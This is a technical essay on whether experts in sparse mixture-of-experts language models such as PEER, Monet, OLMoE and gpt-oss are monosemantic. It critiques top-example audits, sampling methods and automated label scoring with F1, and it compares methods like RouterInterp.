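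The main objection to "monosemantic by construction" is that an ordinary neuron has exactly the same form as a PEER expert, and ordinary neurons are often polysemantic. A dense feed-forward network computes Σ σ(u_i · x) v_i, which is the PEER formula with every expert selected and every routing weight set to 1. Xu Owen He describes product keys as a way to select "a small subset of hidden neurons within a wide MLP layer" (MLP is another name for a feed-forward network). The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found responding to both Korean text and HTTP requests also reads one direction and writes one direction, so this form doesn't guarantee a single meaning. Park and colleagues built Monet to address this polysemanticity.

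### What the router adds

A defender can reply that a rank-one expert differs from a neuron because the router limits which tokens it processes. The expert adds g_i(x) σ(u_i · x) v_i to the token's vector, which is large only if the router selects the expert and u_i also responds. If u_i responds to both chess and tax law but the router never sends the expert tax-law tokens, the expert adds nothing to those tokens.

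This reply is only partly right, because the router also compares the token with a direction, and that direction can overlap with several features for the same reason that u can. Suppose there are 100,000 features, u responds noticeably to 1% of them, and the router independently lets through 1%. A plain neuron would respond to 1,000 features and the expert to about ten, which is far fewer but still more than one. The two selections may also not be independent, since training could align them on a single concept or on several concepts that never occur together. Bricken and colleagues showed that, for a neuron, the second arrangement can give a lower loss.

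The geometry gives some support to the reply when each token goes to one expert. The inputs that reach an expert form a convex region, so any mixture of two vectors in that region also goes to that expert. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that with several experts per token, the region becomes a union of convex pieces, which can lie in quite different parts of the space. PEER, Monet and the geometric-routing models all use several experts per token.

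The evidence from trained models is mixed. Herbst and colleagues find cleaner neurons inside experts, as one would expect if routing helps. A commenter on *research log monet peer sparse experts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a less encouraging result. The commenter's team trained increasingly sparse models, partly inspired by Monet, and at first found that experts specialised only in things that k-means, a simple method for sorting vectors into clusters, would also have found in the residual stream. A router that does no better than k-means has added little. The team later found that experts pick out more abstract functions than those clusters do, and leave properties such as the language of the text in the residual stream. The comment gives no numbers, but every claim about specialised experts ought to be tested against k-means.

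### The evidence from geometric routing

In Ternovtsii and Bilak's models, the router reduces each token's vector to 64 numbers and selects the experts whose learned vectors, called centroids, point in the most similar directions. One version selects 12 experts at once, while another selects four, updates the token's vector, and repeats this twice more.

To find out which words an expert promotes, they multiplied v by the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into word scores, and read the ten highest-scoring words. One expert promotes "before, after, prior, earlier" and another "London, Paris, Berlin, Rome". They did this by hand for all 8,192 experts and judged about 15% to be clear specialists. Another 8% turn one kind of thing into another, such as verb stems into endings, and 12% promote very common tokens and tokenizer artifacts. They call the remaining 65% "moderately polysemantic".

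That last figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the experts are monosemantic by construction. It may overstate the mixing, because an expert that writes information for later layers rather than for the next word could look incoherent when translated into words. But the 15% may also be too generous, since the method examines only what an expert writes. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that u and v are close to right angles in 62.3% of experts, so little can be inferred about what an expert reads from a clean list of output words.

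They also tested whether context affects routing, using the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". The experts selected for the two differed by 86%. The overlap was 14.3% in each of the first two rounds of selection and 33.3% in the third. Two sets of four experts with one in common would overlap by 14.3%, because they share one of seven distinct experts. The test covers only one word, and without a comparison between two sentences about financial banks, it's unclear how much of the difference is due to meaning. More importantly, the test does not address purity, since an expert that receives river banks but not central banks might also receive chess openings.

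A broader test of routing compared grammar with word frequency. In all eight layers, the router separated function words (such as "the" and "were") from content words more clearly than it separated common content words from rare ones, and the difference grew with depth. It also separated 15 frequency-matched pairs of function and content words. This is good evidence that the router does more than sort tokens by how common they are, but a class like "function words" is very broad for calling an expert pure.

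The experiments that change the model are the strongest part of the paper:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Move tokens towards the centroid of an expert for time words | Probability of time words rises by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, and rises on 98% of them |
| Do the same for an expert for places | Median rise of 56% over 39 prompts |
| Block one expert | Probability of its category falls by 33.7% (time), 23.2% (places), 0.4% (connectives such as "moreover") and 0.0% (numbers) |
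| Replace what the place expert writes | Probability of place words falls by 45.8%, with no change on control prompts |

These results show that some labels correctly predict an expert's effect. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but this is a weak control because a random expert out of 1,024 is seldom in use, so blocking it usually changes nothing. Ternovtsii and Bilak give the same explanation for the near-zero results on numbers and connectives. A fairer comparison would block a different expert that the token was using. Moving a token towards a centroid also changes its similarity to every other expert in the layer. When Ternovtsii and Bilak moved tokens towards the time and place experts of one layer at once, the rise in time words shrank from 567% to 41%. An expert that promoted both time and military words would also pass a test that measured only time words.

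Models with a conventional linear router responded to steering about as strongly. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that their router's advantage is that people can read an expert's function from its centroid. They do not claim that their results hold for larger models or larger experts.

If experts were natural units of meaning, a second training run might also be expected to produce the same ones. In a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared the 20 words that each expert promotes most with those of its best match in a model trained from a different random start. The average overlap was 0.13 to 0.15, or about five shared words out of 20. They report this as some 500 times the chance level of 0.0003, but that level is for a single pair of lists, and they took the best match out of 1,024. With a vocabulary of 32,000, the best of 1,024 random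 lists would usually share one word, for an overlap of about 0.03. The experts' overlap is about five times that, so the resemblance between the two runs is real but loose.

### Evidence that would decide between them

Experiments could settle the dispute over neurons and routers. One test that needs little compute would evaluate σ(u · x) for a rank-one expert on all tokens, including those the router sends elsewhere. If the expert responds to many concepts across all tokens but only one among the tokens it receives, the router is making it monosemantic, as defenders of routing claim. If it responds to many concepts in both sets, the expert is a polysemantic neuron that runs less often.

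Another test would compare models that differ only in routing. Ternovtsii and Bilak have trained most of the models needed for this, but they compare them by perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1,024 rank-one experts per layer, learned router | 33.93 |
| Same, with centroids fixed at random | 35.03 |
| Same, with experts assigned by the token's position | 36.04 |
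| Ordinary network, 12 neurons per layer | 34.49 |
| Ordinary network, 1,120 neurons per layer | 29.36 |

The model predicts only slightly better with the learned router than with a random one, so training may put little pressure on routing to be meaningful. If the learned router makes experts monosemantic, a hand count like the one above should find many more specialists under it than under the fixed routers or among the 1,120 ordinary neurons.

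Neither test would detect meanings that belong to a combination of experts. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interpretable by Construction* (2026) gives an example with two units. The first alone means "dog", the second alone means "cat", and both together mean "bird". Each unit then takes part in two meanings, and studying them one at a time would not reveal "bird". The post's author, who builds models based on PEER and Monet with up to 12 active experts per layer, accepts that this could be happening and proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together more often than their separate rates predict. That would find candidates but couldn't confirm them, since experts that each have a single meaning, such as "Paris" and "France", would also be active together. Confirming a candidate would require reading the text on which both experts are active to see whether it has a subject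 that neither expert has alone.

The post is a status report on models that group their experts into pools. Without supervision, some pools have come to specialise in code, biomedical text or academic citations. The author calls interpretability by construction "the guiding vision, not a property I've demonstrated", and lists single-meaning experts among the things still missing. Evidence that an expert's function explains its effect on the model is also missing, because knowing what text activates an expert doesn't show what it computes. All the training runs so far have used fewer than a billion parameters and lasted less than 24 hours on one or two graphics processors.

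## Reading the text that activates an expert most

Much of the evidence for monosemantic experts consists of short lists of text on which an expert is very active. The method behind these lists, the top-example audit, has four steps:

1. Choose a corpus and run the model on it.
2. For every token that the router sends to the expert, record a number for how active the expert is.
3. Sort the tokens by that number and keep the top n, each with some of the text around it.
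4. Read the n passages and name what they have in common.

If one name fits all the passages, the expert appears to have one meaning. Herbst and colleagues take 20 passages per expert from the Pile, a large public text collection, and have a language model read them.

The amount of surrounding text matters, as with the "<=" in a binary search. Two recent protocols for labelling directions and SAE latents use different amounts. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the token and up to 32 tokens before it, while *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses windows of 64 tokens.

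### Choosing what to rank by

A neuron has a single activation value, so ranking its inputs is simple. An expert has a routing weight, an output vector and many neurons, and different ways of turning these into one number can put different text at the top. Suppose that an expert receives 1,000 tokens of three kinds:

| Kind of token | Tokens received | Routing weight | Output length | Impact per token | Total impact |
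|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas in lists | 600 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.3 | 180 |
| First words of sentences | 300 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 | 180 |
| Chemical formulas | 100 | 0.20 | 10 | 2.0 | 200 |

A random sample of the tokens sent to the expert is mostly commas. Ranking the tokens by routing weight gives a list of first words, and ranking them by impact gives a list of chemical formulas. Both ranked lists have a single obvious theme, but chemical formulas make up only 36% of the expert's total impact.

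Herbst and colleagues, who rank by impact, also considered summing the activations of the expert's neurons, but rejected this because the sum does not reflect the expert's output. For example, two neurons can both have an activation of 5 but write in opposite directions, so they cancel out and the expert adds nothing.

Ranking by impact seems best for finding where an expert affects the model. Park and colleagues rank by routing weight, so their lists for Monet contain the tokens that the router assigns most strongly to an expert, even if the expert's output is small.

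### Monet's lists

Park and colleagues show eight to ten top tokens for each of eight experts in the main text of their paper. Most of the tokens come from C4, a collection of web pages. One expert's list looks very clean, since all ten tokens come from names of US states. Other lists are less clear than their headings suggest.

Park and colleagues contrast the expert labelled "Bay Areas" with the expert for "Bayesian". Only three of the "Bay Areas" expert's ten top tokens are "Bay". The other seven are "Water", in the names of organisations such as the San Diego County Water Authority and El Paso Water. A list headed "Chemical Compounds" includes sulphur dioxide and carbon tetrachloride, but also two mentions of mixtures called "Formula F1" and "Formula F2". "Letters next to numbers" would describe that list about as well, and we can't tell from the list alone which description is right.

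The eight experts are a tiny fraction of those in the four models they come from. Park and colleagues call them qualitative examples and don't say how they chose them or how many experts look equally clean. The lists therefore show that some experts have a coherent set of top tokens, but not that this is typical.

An appendix has longer lists, of 19 tokens each, for eight experts grouped by academic subject. Three of them are visibly mixed:

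| Heading | Expert | Top 19 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 101,512 | "Ob" in "Obama" or "Obamacare" (13), "Ins" at the start of a document (5), "best" in "bestie" (1) |
| Biology | 168,250 | Pieces of words beginning with "tort", such as "tortilla" and "tortured" (9), and others, including pieces of "couture" and "sutures" (10) |
| Math | 283 | "mill" in words such as "million" and "milligrams" (12), "cent" in "centimeters" (4), "graph" in "graphic" (3) |

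The documents beginning with "Ins" include ones about insider trading, the fictional detective Inspector Morse, and insulation. A reader who already knows the heading "Economics" might accept insider trading and Obamacare as examples of it. If each word piece counts as a theme, the list has 2.2 effective themes.

The headings probably come from a rule that Park and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper. They assign an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject is at least twice as high as for any other. With 14 subjects, an expert could meet this rule with about 13% of its routing probability on one subject and about 6.7% on each of the others, so the rule does not require a pure expert.

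The list for expert 283 also shows how much the cut-off matters. "Graphic" first appears in tenth place. Some lists in the main text have nine tokens, and a list of that length for this expert would have contained only "million", "millimeters" and "centimeters", so "quantities" would have looked like a good label.

Park and colleagues also had a chat version of Monet explain two of its own experts. They averaged the vectors of the tokens that activate an expert, then asked the model what a word meant, with the average inserted in place of that word. All eight top tokens for expert 232,717 are the last piece of "cartilage". The model's four explanations describe protective membranes, a gelatinous substance and the outer layer of cells, but none mentions cartilage or joints. For the expert labelled "Expertise", one explanation is close ("a person who has a particular skill or talent"), but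 another describes a member of an organisation.

This method is especially unsuitable for testing purity because it averages vectors. If an expert responds to two unrelated concepts, the average of their vectors may resemble neither, and a reader could not tell from the answer that there were two. Park and colleagues say they have demonstrated these explanations only qualitatively.

### Random images instead of top ones

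In *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, Oldfield and colleagues instead showed, for each expert in their image classifiers, a random selection of the images on which its coefficient, the equivalent of a routing weight, was at least 0.5. The coefficients are never negative and add up to 1, so on these images the expert's coefficient is at least as large as all the others combined.

The expert for alligators, limousines and a quilt comes from a layer with 32 experts, where some mixing is hard to avoid because the images belong to 1,000 classes, about 31 per expert. In a layer with 256 experts, many experts seemed to process only one class of image or one broader category.

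This is better evidence than Monet's lists. Oldfield and colleagues showed the first few experts in numerical order, which leaves little room for picking the cleanest. They also drew images at random from everything above the threshold, so a second or third theme had a fair chance of appearing. If they had shown the highest-ranked images instead, alligators might have filled the whole row. However, the threshold still excludes every image on which the expert plays a smaller part.

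Oldfield and colleagues' evidence for language models is weaker. They trained a version of GPT-2, a small language model, with 256 experts per layer. The main text shows four hand-picked experts, including one that responds to compound adjectives and another that responds to equality and comparison operators. An appendix shows many experts without such filtering. The model itself generated the text, a million sequences of 100 tokens, so concepts that it seldom writes about would also be rare in the audit. They say that experts are not always monosemantic, and they treat their readings of the images as hypotheses, which they also test by deleting experts.

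### Two ways to miss a theme

Ranking tokens by impact can make a top-example audit miss a concept. Suppose an expert handles two concepts, A and B, equally often. Its impact averages 5 on A tokens and 4 on B tokens, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Out of 30,000 tokens, about 20 A tokens and an average of 0.5 B tokens have an impact above 8. B makes up about 2% of this top list, even though it accounts for half of the expert's tokens and 44% of its total impact.

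A longer corpus makes this worse, because the top 20 become more extreme and B becomes rarer among them. Reading further down the list can help, but with millions of tokens the reader might have to read thousands of passages.

A random sample avoids this problem but can miss a theme by chance. If a theme makes up a share p of the expert's tokens, n random draws miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

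| Share of the theme | 10 draws | 20 draws | 50 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |

These figures are optimistic, because a reader who sees one odd passage may dismiss it as noise. If a reader needs two passages to recognise a theme, they will miss a 10% theme in 20 draws 39% of the time, and a 5% theme 74% of the time. A reader needs 59 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing a 5% theme even once.

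It's much easier to notice that an expert is mixed than to identify everything it handles. Suppose 60% of an expert's tokens belong to one theme and the rest are split among eight themes of 5% each. A random sample of 20 tokens will probably miss some of the eight smaller themes, but the chance that all 20 belong to the main theme is about 1 in 27,000. If all 20 do belong to one theme, up to about 14% of the expert's tokens could still belong to others, at the 95% confidence level.

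The formula doesn't apply to top lists because they are not random samples. We can't use the twenty passages with the highest impact to put an upper bound on how much else the expert handles.

### The interpretability illusion

Researchers knew about this problem before they began to read lists of the text that most activates experts in large language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can appear to encode one simple concept when it encodes something much more complicated. The same illusion arises for linear combinations of several neurons' activations. A clear theme in the sentences that activate a neuron most is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has only one meaning.

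Bolukbasi and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, each corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. Second, the top examples for any direction are the inputs whose BERT vectors reach furthest along it, at the edge of the set of all vectors. If inputs with neighbouring vectors resemble each other, the top examples will tend to share a theme whichever direction someone picks.

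The geometric argument also applies to experts, because a linear router scores an expert by taking the dot product of the token's vector with a fixed direction. The tokens with the highest router scores are therefore the top examples for that direction. If random directions also give lists with clear themes, a theme in an expert's list may come from the model's vectors rather than from the expert. Ranking by impact changes the order, but the router has still selected the tokens by direction.

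The choice of corpus can also make an expert look more specialized than it is. Lasy and colleagues found one that handles both preprocessor directives and the names of herbs and spices. It would look like a pure code expert in a collection of programs and a pure cookery expert in a collection of recipes.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compares SAE latents across four corpora in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It bases each explanation on the ten sentences with the highest activation. Its main conclusion is that choices in the procedure dominate the variation in explanation scores. One experiment uses only latents that are active in all four corpora, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the latents that depend most on the choice of corpus. This should be less of a problem for experts, since load balancing keeps nearly all of them in use on any large and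 varied corpus.

### A better audit

The simplest improvement is to read text from every level of activation. For each SAE latent, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, up to 30 in total. This sample can include themes that never appear among the top examples, but it may still miss some by chance. If a theme occurs only in the weakest quarter and makes up 20% of it, five draws miss it 33% of the time.

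The sampling method should match the claim being made about the expert. If tokens are sampled uniformly from those routed to the expert, each theme's share of the sample helps estimate how pure the routing is. If they are sampled in proportion to their impact, the shares estimate how the expert's total impact divides among themes. For the expert with commas, first words and chemical formulas, uniform sampling gives expected shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and sampling by impact gives 32%, 32% and 36%, so neither method would suggest that it is a chemistry expert.

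Another option is to choose passages that differ from each other. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* describes an experiment that gives the same explainer 16 examples in each condition and changes only how they are chosen. One condition uses the 16 top windows, with no more than one from any document, so that a repeated phrase in one document cannot fill the list. Another picks its 16 from 64 texts, repeatedly adding the one whose content words overlap least with those of the texts already chosen.

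If the 64 texts are a random sample of those on which a unit is active, there is a 96% chance that they include a theme found in 5% of such texts, and this method is likely to pick it out. But the method is designed to favour unusual passages, so estimating how common each theme is requires a random sample rather than the 16 examples.

The corpus also has to be chosen carefully. In one of the Monet lists under the heading "Math", 14 of the 19 tokens come from the phrase "Bureau of Labor Statistics". Limiting each document to one passage would not fix this, because many documents contain the phrase. Testing the expert on mathematics textbooks and scientific papers would show whether it handles statistics in general or mainly the names of government agencies.

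Readers should not know the proposed label or where the passages came from. A good test would show them sets of an expert's top passages, random text, and the top passages for random directions, in mixed order, and ask them to describe every pattern they find. If they find themes in the random directions as often as in the experts, the test has not shown that experts are special. Several readers should judge each set, because one person may see two themes where another sees only one. Language models used as readers need similar instructions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* prompts for a one-sentence description, which leaves little room to report several unrelated themes.

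Finally, an audit should report how many passages do not fit the label, counting only passages that were not used to write it. It should also report how often the label fits random text, since a label such as "punctuation" fits many tokens unrelated to the expert. Three misfits in 20 passages drawn at random from the expert's tokens suggest that 15% of those tokens fall outside the label, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%. With 30 misfits in 200, the interval narrows to roughly 10% to 21%.

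Reading 200 passages for each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts would take one person about 570 hours at ten seconds per passage. Reading them for a random sample of 50 experts would take about 28 hours and would still give an estimate of how many experts are pure. That would be more informative than reading passages for a much larger set of experts chosen because they looked clean. A language model could practically cover every expert, but its judgements would need checking. Researchers usually check them by testing how well the label it gives an expert predicts where that expert is active.

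## Scoring how well a written label predicts an expert

If a label for an expert, such as "closes LaTeX brackets", is accurate, someone who knows only the label should be able to pick out new passages on which the expert is active. Researchers automate this test with two language models. One, the explainer, reads passages on which the expert is active and writes a label. The other, the scorer, gets the label and passages the explainer hasn't seen, and predicts which of them activate the expert. The label's score depends on how well these predictions match the expert's real activity.

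### Simulation and detection

Bills and colleagues introduced the method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 write labels for neurons in GPT-2 and then simulate each neuron, which means predicting from the label how active it would be at every token of a passage. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and real activations, so it runs from −1 to 1.

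Suppose a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and a scorer using a scale from 1 to 10 predicts 1, 1, 9, 1 and 1. The correlation is 0.97 even though the scorer missed the weaker activation, because the strongest tokens largely determine the score. Individual predictions are also less stable than the correlation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), repeating a simulation on identical inputs gave exactly the same number for fewer than one token in ten, but the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.995 or more.

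Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) proposed a test called detection that needs less, because the scorer only predicts whether an SAE latent is active anywhere in a passage. They argue that this is the most important thing for a label to predict, since a latent is inactive on nearly all text.

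That argument is weaker for experts. An OLMoE expert receives one token in eight. If routing were independent from token to token, 98.6% of 32-token passages would activate any given expert at least once, so asking whether a passage activates it would be almost pointless. Researchers who score experts therefore mark particular tokens in each passage and ask whether those tokens fit the label. This resembles fuzzing, another test that Paulo and colleagues devised, in which the scorer judges whether the right tokens are marked. A label that names the right tokens but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection.

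Detection and fuzzing test a label against the text that activates a unit, so they can undervalue a label that accurately describes the unit's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes a model produce words related to reputation. The text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6. A label for an expert that closes every kind of bracket could be undervalued for the same reason.

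Labels also depend on which passages the explainer is given. When Paulo and colleagues gave it only the passages with the highest activation, it often produced concise, specific labels that fitted those passages but not the rest of the latent's activity. When they drew passages from each tenth of the activation range, the labels were sometimes too broad to be useful.

Researchers often summarise the scorer's answers with the F1 score. Precision (P) is the share of accepted passages that really activate the unit, and recall (R) is the share of activating passages that the scorer accepts. F1 combines them:

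F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A test might use ten passages that activate the expert (positives) and ten that don't (negatives). If the scorer accepts nine positives and three negatives using one label, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and F1 is 0.82. If it accepts seven positives and no negatives using another label, precision is 1, recall is 0.7 and F1 is again 0.82. The first label is somewhat too broad and the second is too narrow, but F1 doesn't distinguish them.

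### Short labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues applied this method to whole experts. They labelled the experts in eight layers of OLMoE, three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three layers of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Baidu. That comes to roughly 1,100 experts. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one random 32-token passage from each document until there are 2 million tokens, or about 62,500 passages.
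2. For each expert, rank the passages by the expert's highest impact on any single token, and keep the top 40.
3. Give the explainer 20 of these, with up to five of the most active tokens in each passage and the three tokens that the expert promotes most at each of them.
4. Give the scorer the label, ten more of the expert's top 40 as positives, and ten passages from the top 40s of other experts in the same layer as negatives.

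Gemini 3 Flash Preview was both the explainer and the scorer. The explainer hadn't seen the test passages, but the positive ones came from the same top 40 (the top 0.06% of the sample) as the passages it had seen. Its instructions were to find something common to all the examples and state it as a "single, precise hypothesis" of 3 to 12 words, which left little room to report unrelated themes.

Most experts scored above 0.8, and scores were high in every layer examined. Qwen3 had the highest average, with many experts above 0.9, while ERNIE's scores were somewhat lower and more variable. Herbst and colleagues conclude that labels are more reliable when a model uses a smaller fraction of its experts per token. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, and ERNIE doesn't fit it well. The researchers describe ERNIE as one of the denser models, but it selects 6 of its 66 experts for each token,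 or 9%, compared with 12.5% in OLMoE. Counting its two shared experts, which process every token, raises the figure to 12%.

A label could also reach an F1 of 0.8 while fitting half of the passages chosen for other experts. If the scorer accepts all ten positives and five of the ten negatives, precision is 10/15, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Scores for individual experts are also imprecise. If recall is nine out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Averages over hundreds of experts are much more reliable.

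Some labels, even if accurate, barely distinguish one expert from another. In layer 1 of OLMoE, expert 7 is labeled "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, specialized terminology, or technical abbreviations" and expert 8 is labeled "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, technical terms, and complex identifiers". Several other labels in that layer are similar.

Other labels are much more specific. One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, and its label scored a perfect 1.0. Another completes the terminology of role-playing games, and its label scored 0.82. But a high score doesn't guarantee that the label describes the right property. The label for expert 60 in layer 9 concerns names and places from "non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", and it scored 0.88. Herbst and colleagues studied this expert more closely and concluded that it responds to recurring letter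 patterns inside names and transliterated words. One of its top passages is a disclaimer for the financial website GuruFocus. The label scored well because Asian and African names contain many of these patterns.

Herbst and colleagues also analysed five labels that failed:

| Expert | What the label describes | What it leaves out or gets wrong | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1, expert 2 | Endings of names, brands and technical terms | The expert responds to tokens that follow "up", "off", "we" and similar beginnings | 0.38 |
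| OLMoE, layer 11, expert 5 | The second half of common abbreviations | Beginnings of words, file paths and web addresses | 0.46 |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 10 | Verbs of achievement and overcoming | Ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call" | 0.18 |
| Qwen3, layer 24, expert 76 | Philosophical, legal or logical propositions | Explanations and general truths on any subject | 0.30 |
| ERNIE, layer 15, expert 54 | Explanations that follow "this" or "that" | Explanations without such a pronoun | 0.18 |

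They blame the explainer for these failures. This is convincing for the verbs, since a slightly broader label would have covered nearly everything. It is less clear for expert 5 in layer 11. The abbreviation "i.e." accounts for 11 of the 20 passages the explainer saw, and the others include "An" at the start of "Answers", "j" at the start of "jungle", and the drive letters in file paths. One could describe all of these as the opening characters of a longer string, or say that the expert has several unrelated functions. We can't tell from a low score alone whether the explainer chose a poor label or the expert has no good short label.

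Herbst and colleagues claim that experts are monosemantic enough for a short label to be useful, but not that they are "entirely monosemantic". They recommend treating the labels as tentative summaries and checking them by ablation and on unfamiliar kinds of text. They are more confident in their plain-language summary for the ICML machine learning conference, where they say they verified that the descriptions were "meaningful and not just plausible". They based this partly on an attribution test of a small sample of experts.

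### MoE-X: scores for neurons

People sometimes wrongly treat high label scores for the neurons in a mixture-of-experts model as scores for its experts. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) designed MoE-X, in which each layer has eight experts and uses two per token. They changed the experts' activation function so that most neurons are exactly zero on any given token, and they built a router that favours the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons.

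The MoE-X detection test covers 1,000 randomly chosen neurons. For each neuron, the scorer judged 100 passages that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. This sample is much fairer than one with only the highest-activating passages. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was both explainer and scorer. The smaller MoE-X model matched the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 in accuracy (the share of correct answers), and the medium-sized model did better. This result doesn't settle whether MoE-X's experts are monosemantic, because an expert can have monosemantic neurons without being monosemantic itself.

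Yang and colleagues also trained small models on records of chess games, where researchers know which properties of the board a model should represent. For each property, they found the neuron whose activity predicts it best and recorded that neuron's F1. The coverage score is the average of these F1 values over all the properties. The reconstruction score measures how well one can recover the state of the board from the neurons.

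| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model similar to GPT-2 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Monet, horizontal version | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, vertical version | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture-of-experts model | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all of the improvement in coverage over the dense model comes from using an ordinary mixture-of-experts layer, and MoE-X's special design mainly improves reconstruction. PEER and Monet, which have many very small experts, score below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect product keys are responsible, because they make the routing weights of different experts depend on each other.

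Coverage counts only the best neuron for each property, so it is closer to a test of whether each concept has a good neuron than a test of monosemanticity. A model could get a high score from a few clean neurons even if each of the others responded to many concepts.

### Labels that list several themes

Lasy and colleagues expected experts to handle several unrelated micro-domains, so their labelling method, RouterInterp, lets a label include more than one. It first uses an SAE to find the latents that cause the router to select an expert.

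The router selects expert i if its score h_i is higher than the k-th highest score among the other experts, which we can call τ_i. The difference is the routing margin:

m_i(x) = h_i(x) − τ_i(x)

In the four-expert example from the first section, the scores were 1.0, −1.0, 2.0 and 0.0, and the router kept two experts. To be selected, expert 1 needs a score above the second-highest score among the other three, which is 0.0, so its margin is 1.0. Suppose one latent contributes 1.5 to this margin. Without that latent, the margin would be about −0.5, and the router would select expert 4 instead.

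Lasy and colleagues estimate the contribution of latent f from its activation z_f, its direction d_f and the gradient of the margin (how fast the margin changes as the token's vector moves in each direction):

c_if(x) = z_f · (d_f · ∇m_i(x))

They set negative contributions to zero, average the rest over the tokens the expert receives, and subtract the average over the tokens it doesn't receive. A latent that raises the margin equally on all tokens therefore scores zero. Each latent can belong to at most one expert, and each expert keeps its 45 highest-scoring latents.

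For each of these latents, the explainer, Claude Sonnet 5, receives two sets of passages. The latent is active in both sets, but the router selects the expert only in the first. The explainer then writes one description of when the router selects the expert, merging similar patterns and keeping unrelated ones separate.

The RouterInterp label for expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists four kinds of text: words for bruises and other injuries, technical and structured writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes. If this label is accurate, the expert is clearly mixed in the routing sense. A high score for a RouterInterp label is therefore evidence that someone can describe an expert, but not that the expert has one meaning. The entry on technical writing is also very broad, covering code, mathematics, legal citations and medical terms, even though the prompt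 told the explainer to avoid catch-all phrases such as "technical text".

### The re-test

Lasy and colleagues compared their labels with labels from the method of Herbst and colleagues, whose explainer prompt they reused. Each expert's test had 15 positive passages, each containing at least one token that the router sends to the expert, and 85 negative passages containing none. They marked the expert's tokens in the positives and random tokens in the negatives, and matched the typical number of marks so that the scorer, GPT-5.6 Luna, couldn't tell positives from negatives by counting marks.

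They also tested several simpler methods. The simplest has no written label at all. It lists the 100 tokens that the router most often sends to an expert, and accepts a passage if any marked token is on the list. Another version uses pairs of neighbouring tokens. In other versions, a language model turns these statistics into a written label, or reads whole passages ranked by routing score. These are the mean F1 scores on gpt-oss-20b:

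| Method | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 |
| Label from passages ranked by routing score | 0.42 |
| Label from token pairs | 0.42 |
| Label from passages ranked by impact, with promoted tokens | 0.38 |
| Label from single tokens | 0.35 |
| List of token pairs, no label | 0.31 |
| List of single tokens, no label | 0.30 |

The method of Herbst and colleagues, which ranks by impact, had a mean score of 0.383. On OLMoE its mean was 0.305, lower than the 0.342 from the list of single tokens. RouterInterp scored 0.602 on OLMoE and had the highest score in every layer of both models.

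The low average on OLMoE comes partly from the 19% of experts whose impact-based labels scored exactly zero, meaning the scorer didn't correctly accept any positive passages. The remaining 81% averaged about 0.38. Lasy and colleagues found that the zero-scoring labels were too narrow. They argue that passages chosen by any single ranking can't cover all of an expert's unrelated micro-domains, so the label either describes the most prominent one or becomes too general to be useful.

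The precision and recall figures fit this explanation. On gpt-oss-20b, labels from token pairs were relatively narrow, with an average precision of 0.39 and recall of 0.59. Labels from passages ranked by routing score were broad, with a precision of 0.30 and recall of 0.81. RouterInterp's labels had a precision of 0.47 and recall of 0.64, both higher than those of the token-pair labels. They had higher precision but lower recall than the broad labels, and whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the test passages are positives.

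### How the share of positives changes F1

The re-test's scores look far worse than the original ones, but the two sets are not comparable. One reason is purely arithmetical. Let p be the positive share, the fraction of test passages on which the unit is really active, and consider a scorer that ignores the label and always answers yes. It accepts every positive, so its recall is 1. It also accepts everything else, so its precision is p. Therefore

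F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With ten positives and ten negatives, the proportion of positives, p, is 0.5, and a scorer that always answers yes gets 0.67. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, p is 0.15 and the same scorer gets 0.26. Lasy and colleagues point out this difference. A score of 0.6 is therefore worse than always answering yes in the first test but much better in the second.

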